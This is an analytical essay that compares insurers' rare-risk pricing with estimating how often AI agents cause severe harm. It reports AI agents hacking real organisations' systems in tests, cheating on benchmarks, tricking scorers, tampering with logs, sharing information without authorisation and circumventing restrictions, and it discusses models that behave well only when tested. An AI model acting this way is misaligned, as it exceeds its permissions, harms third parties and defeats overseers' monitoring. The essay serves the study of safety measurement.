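The US insurer Lemonade charges Tesla owners half price for each mile driven with Full Self-Driving (FSD). The car sends Lemonade data on whether a person or FSD was driving, so customers do not need a separate device. Lemonade launched the product in Arizona in January 2026 and planned to add Oregon in February (Bloomberg, *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use*, 2026). It expanded to Colorado in June (Recamara, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*, 2026).

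Lemonade justifies the discount with Tesla's data rather than its own claims data. It says that FSD miles are twice as safe as manual ones and cites reductions of 52% in all crashes, 14% on highways and 63% on other roads. The overall reduction therefore depends on the mix of roads, and so does the right discount. The 14% reduction on highways is also hard to reconcile with the 45% in Tesla's dashboard. The two figures may cover different crashes, hardware or periods, but an insurer would need to know which one applies to its customers.

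Other insurers have made different choices. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) describes pricing by distance for driverless taxis. Finland's transport agency recognised the Dutch approval of FSD in November. The headline of the Finnish article, Moottori's *Vakuutusyhtiötä ei kiinnosta, onko sinulla Teslan uusi järjestelmä käytössä* (2026), translates as "The insurance company doesn't care whether you use Tesla's new system".

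Lemonade could soon check its discount against its own claims. If its customers drive half their miles with FSD and those miles have half the claim rate, about 70 claims would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference in claim rates. That would not be enough to tell whether the right discount was 50% or 30%. Lemonade would also need to know whether FSD was on at the time of each crash or shortly before, compare similar roads and conditions, and repeat the test after major updates.

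## What carries over to estimating the risk of rare harm from AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by taking actions in software or the world, such as running code or making payments. Estimating how often an agent will cause serious harm is like the motor insurer's problem, because an agent may complete thousands or millions of tasks for every disaster. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such disasters, including deleting a company's working database, leaking sensitive data and making an irreversible financial transaction.

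### From drivers to agents

Developers already record smaller violations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. Treating these cases as near-misses is an inference, as is most of the comparison in the table.

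| In motor insurance | For AI agents | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: years insured or distance driven | Tasks, actions or hours with given permissions | Developers count test runs; allowing for permissions is an inference |
| Severe crash | Serious loss, such as a deleted database | Examples from Yang and colleagues |
| Near-miss | An unauthorised action that a safeguard blocked, that someone reversed or that did no harm | Anthropic describes such actions; the comparison is an inference |
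| Driver | One version of a model, with its instructions, tools and permissions | Inference |
| Portfolio | All the deployments that a developer runs or an insurer covers | Inference |

An agent's exposure to a given harm depends on its permissions. An agent that can only read files cannot delete them, so even a million of its tasks add no exposure to deletion, just as time spent parked adds nothing to a driver's risk of causing a crash.

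A blocked action is also different evidence from a harmless one, because the rate of harm then depends on how often the safeguard fails. If an agent attempts a forbidden payment once in 10,000 tasks and the safeguard misses one attempt in 1,000, one task in 10 million ends in a loss. But a developer who counts attempts from the safeguard's log will not see the ones it missed, which are the ones that do harm.

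### What 100,000 clean tests allow

Suppose an agent completes 100,000 test tasks without a severe event. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000 tasks, or 30 severe events a day if users give it a million tasks a day. It would take 3 million clean tests to lower that bound to one a day, and about 1.1 billion to lower it to one a year. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that if each request has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, a system handling a million requests a day will produce about one a day.

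A developer can run 3 million tests much sooner than a driver can complete 60 clean years. But the rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the tasks users will set. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each gives 100,000 runs but only 1,000 different tasks. For failures that depend on the task, the bound is therefore 3 per 1,000 tasks, or 3,000 failures a day at the same volume. The Spanish near-miss study similarly overstated its evidence by copying each driver's claims record into many weekly rows.

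### Forecasting from tests to deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model will give a particular harmful answer. A model that refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000 will usually pass a single test, but its p of 0.0001 measures how close it came to failing, much as time to collision measures how close two cars came to crashing.

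They convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and look at the highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that, in this range, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the riskiest of n prompts, they find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n and convert that score back into a probability. Like crash rates calculated from near-misses, the forecast depends on whether the fitted pattern holds beyond the data.

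Suppose the line gives a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the riskiest of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by a third again.

| Number of prompts | Probability of the harmful answer for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
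| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A model that answered all 1,000 test prompts safely could still receive a prompt in deployment that has a 1 in 15 chance of producing a harmful answer.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. In most tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

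The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Most forecasts were useful, but a developer would not know in advance whether a given forecast was one of the very bad ones.

Another test came closer to what agents do. Jones and colleagues asked a model multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the undesirable answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had raised that probability above 0.5. They warn that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended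 work.

The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, and both drew prompts from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how a test can miss a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a forbidden request, a million test prompts will probably include none of them, while ten billion prompts in deployment will include about 100. A line fitted to the test results then describes only the ordinary prompts.

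Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Their remedy is to train the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game in which a model had to keep a password secret and a grid with rare traps. The training changes a score only when doing so would lower the risk, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. Motor insurers can reward careful driving, but they cannot retrain drivers to make their crashes follow a formula.

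### Making rare failures common

Forecasting extends a curve beyond the observed failures, but another approach is to produce failures on purpose and then correct the estimate for having done so. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on small models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often random inputs would make a model output a particular token (a word or part of a word) next. To find the true frequencies, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. They then gave each method only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling, to estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

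Importance sampling chooses inputs that make the rare output more likely. If an input x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the altered test, then

estimated probability = average of [p(x)/q(x) if the rare output occurs, otherwise 0].

Suppose 100 of 1,000 altered inputs produce the rare output, and each of those 100 was 100,000 times as likely in the test as in ordinary use. The estimated probability of the rare output in ordinary use is then 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million. An insurer could estimate crash risk the same way by watching people drive mainly on ice and giving each crash a small weight, if it knew exactly how often they normally drive on ice.

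Wu and Hilton's other approach uses the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. The better of their two versions splits each set of activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, so that n samples give n² artificial ones. This method works without finding an input that causes the failure. Importance sampling was more accurate in their tests, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens and the "failure" was a single output token, which is much simpler than an agent carrying out a harmful plan.

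Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. An insurer would make the same mistake if it concluded from a clean record that a driver could not crash. They also found that the best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. A method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates carried a heavy penalty, as they would for an insurer worried about ruin.

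Yang and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and study chance variation in the model's output. They alter the model until the rare event becomes common, then reweight the results. For one group of events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Errors were still large, however. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The larger of their two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), because checking the method on larger models would have taken too much computation.

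Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to 313 harmful requests and five models with safety training. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples. They also show that testing each request once can understate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it had 10,000 attempts at each. Small changes in wording had an even larger effect. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings, none designed as an attack.

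Long tasks remain a problem for these methods, because risk accumulates over many steps and an early mistake changes what the agent does next. If the steps were independent, a one-in-a-million chance of serious failure at each of 100 steps would add up to about one in 10,000 per task. Angell and colleagues studied single answers. They suggest simulating users to extend the method to longer exchanges, but the estimate would then also depend on the quality of the simulation.

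### The incidents of 2026 as near-miss data

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents across six runs. Claude was doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a computer to find hidden data. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

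The review had missed a January incident, which Anthropic discovered only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

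The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a far higher rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for the exercise, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its general releases.

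| Record | Events | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 9 runs | 43 runs | 21% |
| Anthropic's July review | 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 0.004% |
| Anthropic's September search | 4 incidents | about 481 million transcripts | 0.0000008% |

Each rate in the table is about 5,000 times the one below it. The models and the types of event differ, but much of the gap probably comes from unequal exposure. Such an incident was hardly possible in most of the 481 million transcripts, because the model had neither a hacking task nor a connection to outside systems, while every AISI run had both. To compare the records, an insurer would need to count only the runs in which an agent had a hacking task and a working connection to outside systems. That number may be far smaller than 141,006.

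The choice of denominator affects the estimated rate more than chance does. A 95% interval for AISI's rate runs from about 11% to 35%, so the upper end is roughly three times the lower. That interval applies to similar tests with the safeguards off, so it is little help in estimating the rate among customers who use Claude for office work.

Anthropic's October report sorts unintended actions into four types. These categories help developers find and fix faults, but to calculate a rate, an insurer also needs the number of events of each type and the number of tasks in which the model had similar access. The insurer would also have to define severity beforehand, because people would disagree about whether unauthorised access to a real company's systems is a near-miss or a harm in itself if nothing was lost.

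Insurers usually learn of crashes because somebody wants compensation, but a developer may have to search for an agent's near-misses. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

Insurers allow for late claims by adding an estimate of losses that have happened but haven't been reported. A developer could do the same for incidents it hasn't found yet. If it usually finds half of its incidents within six months, it should roughly double the count for the latest half-year. To estimate that fraction, it has to keep searching old records. Anthropic's wide search found all four known incidents, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

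Routine monitoring could provide better data. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (model outputs) and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. At a million completions a day, that would mean fewer than 100 circumventions and fewer than two transfers a day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Each correct alert identifies a near-miss with a known time, model version and set of permissions, which is more detail than an insurer gets about a hard brake from an accelerometer.

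### Did minor events point to the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

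In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments shared information without permission.

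The cheating and unauthorised messages were therefore warning signs. They were minor violations compared with breaking into another company, and a monitor that stopped the test when they appeared might have limited the damage. It is less clear whether anyone could have used them to predict the break-in. Suppose agents cheat in 1,000 large tests a year and attack an outside company in one of them. Only one warning in 1,000 would then be followed by an attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, which would help show how often minor violations lead to serious ones.

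*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* could not settle whether earlier events pointed to the one it examined. In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that the agents' activity had begun before 7 July and continued after the 13th. They also noted that the investigators' fixed list of questions did not include whether the activity was part of a broader pattern. A motor insurer in that position would have a detailed account of one crash but no record of the driver's previous year.

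The 1,200 agents shared information and were doing the same kind of task, so the evidence from them is closer to that from one large event than from 1,200 independent near-misses. The tasks may also have contributed to the violations. Readers quote the investigators' estimate that agents could not exploit 30 to 40% of the target programs in the intended way. If impossible tasks encourage cheating, the rate of violations in such a test needs a correction before it is applied to routine work, just as a crash rate from icy roads would need one before an insurer applied it to ordinary driving.

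### Where agents differ from drivers

Anthropic uses smaller failures, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, as reference points for studying larger threats. This can help developers design safeguards, but it doesn't show how often small failures lead to large ones. As with driving, if near-misses are imperfectly correlated with severe harm, they can explain only a limited share of the differences in risk. Nobody can estimate that correlation without data on severe events.

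Motor insurers have far more claims to learn from than AI developers have serious incidents. If Anthropic's four incidents were independent, a 95% interval for the expected number would run from 1.1 to 10.2. But all four happened in tests from the same partner and involved the same kind of misconfiguration, so they may be closer to a single event, for which the interval runs from 0.03 to 5.6. A ratio of severe events to near-misses based on one severe event could be wrong by a factor of 40, even if the near-miss count were perfect.

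Models also change quickly. As with self-driving taxis, all users of one version contribute to a shared record, but an update makes part of that record obsolete. In the tests that *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18 to 25% of cases in which the test had already started it on a destructive course, compared with 40 to 48% for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. An insurer that priced the new model on the old one's record would have overestimated this risk about twofold, and after another update it could underestimate the risk instead. An Anthropic risk report bases part of its case on Opus 4.6's continuity with past models, which is reasonable if the versions are similar, but that similarity has to be tested.

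One fault in an AI agent can affect many customers at once, as can a fault in software shared by many cars. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 through an agent. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the yearly total typically differs from that by about $1 million. If they all come from a shared fault that hits every firm at the same time, on average once in 100 years, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

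Drivers seldom face opponents who search for the exact situation in which they will crash. Agents do, so the rate of harm depends partly on who uses them. *SCARCE* (2026) therefore asks how likely a safety violation is per exchange when a given fraction of users are hostile. If that fraction is h, the overall rate is

(1 − h) × rate with ordinary users + h × rate with hostile users.

Suppose an ordinary exchange has a one-in-10-million chance of a violation, a hostile one has a 1% chance, and one exchange in 1,000 is hostile. The overall rate is then about one in 100,000, and nearly all violations come from hostile users. If attackers find a method that works twice as often, the rate doubles even though the model has not changed. Past records predict such changes poorly, because attackers learn from each other and choose the weakest target.

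### What developers can do that insurers cannot

A developer can also restart an agent from a saved record, change one detail and run it again, whereas an insurer cannot rerun a driver's near-miss. Anthropic did this with a transcript from one of its four incidents, making it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so confusion about the setting does not fully explain its behavior.

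Repeats could also help with the lack of severe events. For harm that develops through a near-miss,

P(severe harm) = P(near-miss) × P(severe harm, given a near-miss).

Parulekar and Liu's method uses the same principle, called multilevel splitting, to break a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. Suppose 100,000 tasks contain ten near-misses, and the developer reruns each near-miss 1,000 times in a realistic simulation. If five of those 10,000 reruns end in severe harm, the estimate is 0.0001 × 0.0005, or one severe event in 20 million tasks. Ordinary testing would need about 60 million tasks without severe harm to establish a bound that low.

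This is an advantage over telematics, where researchers have to wait for crashes to learn how near-misses relate to them. But the calculation still depends on only ten near-misses, and all five harmful reruns might start from the same one. It also leaves out harm that isn't preceded by a recognisable near-miss, like a crash in which the driver never reacts. Developers also need to keep the model available. According to the LessWrong discussion, the Hugging Face investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

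Additional test runs are less informative if an agent behaves differently when tested. Drivers had about 30% fewer claims while monitored, but their scores still predicted their later claims. An AI system that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass any number of tests and still be dangerous in use. Wu and Hilton discuss this possibility and suggest estimating the risk over a range of inputs wide enough to include any situation the system might encounter in use.

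Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. An insurer cannot tell from test results alone whether they overstate or understate the risk. It needs records from real use, including records of tasks where nothing went wrong, to see whether the agent commits minor violations as often as it did in tests with the same permissions.

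### How insurers treat the risk

Insurers started to sell cover for AI errors before they had much claims experience. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported on a policy, from insurers at Lloyd's of London and the start-up Armilla, that covers legal claims against a company when its AI tool performs worse than expected. It could pay, for instance, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A sample of a few hundred answers is enough to detect such a drop. The policy therefore depends on errors that are frequent enough for the insurer to measure, and avoids much of the difficulty of estimating how often a tool that works as expected will cause a disaster.

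Other insurers have moved to exclude the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, the data broker in the General Motors case, also writes standard policy wording for US insurers. It prepared optional generative AI exclusions for use in general liability policies from January 2026.

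Standards may help insurers price the risk of AI agents. In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it intends as a basis for insurance. The standard calls for independent tests of matters such as harmful outputs and how agents use their tools. An insurer could use the results much as it uses a driving score, to sort customers by risk before it has their claims data. But it would still have to show that agents with good results cause fewer losses.

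Without that evidence, an insurer could defend a very wide range of prices. Suppose a firm runs a million agent tasks a year and a severe failure costs $10,000. If the only evidence is 100,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the expected loss is $300,000 a year. If the true failure rate is one in 10 million tasks, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. An insurer can still offer cover if it limits what it pays for any one fault across all its customers and bases its prices on each agent's permissions. An agent that needs approval for every payment can lose less than one that can empty an account.
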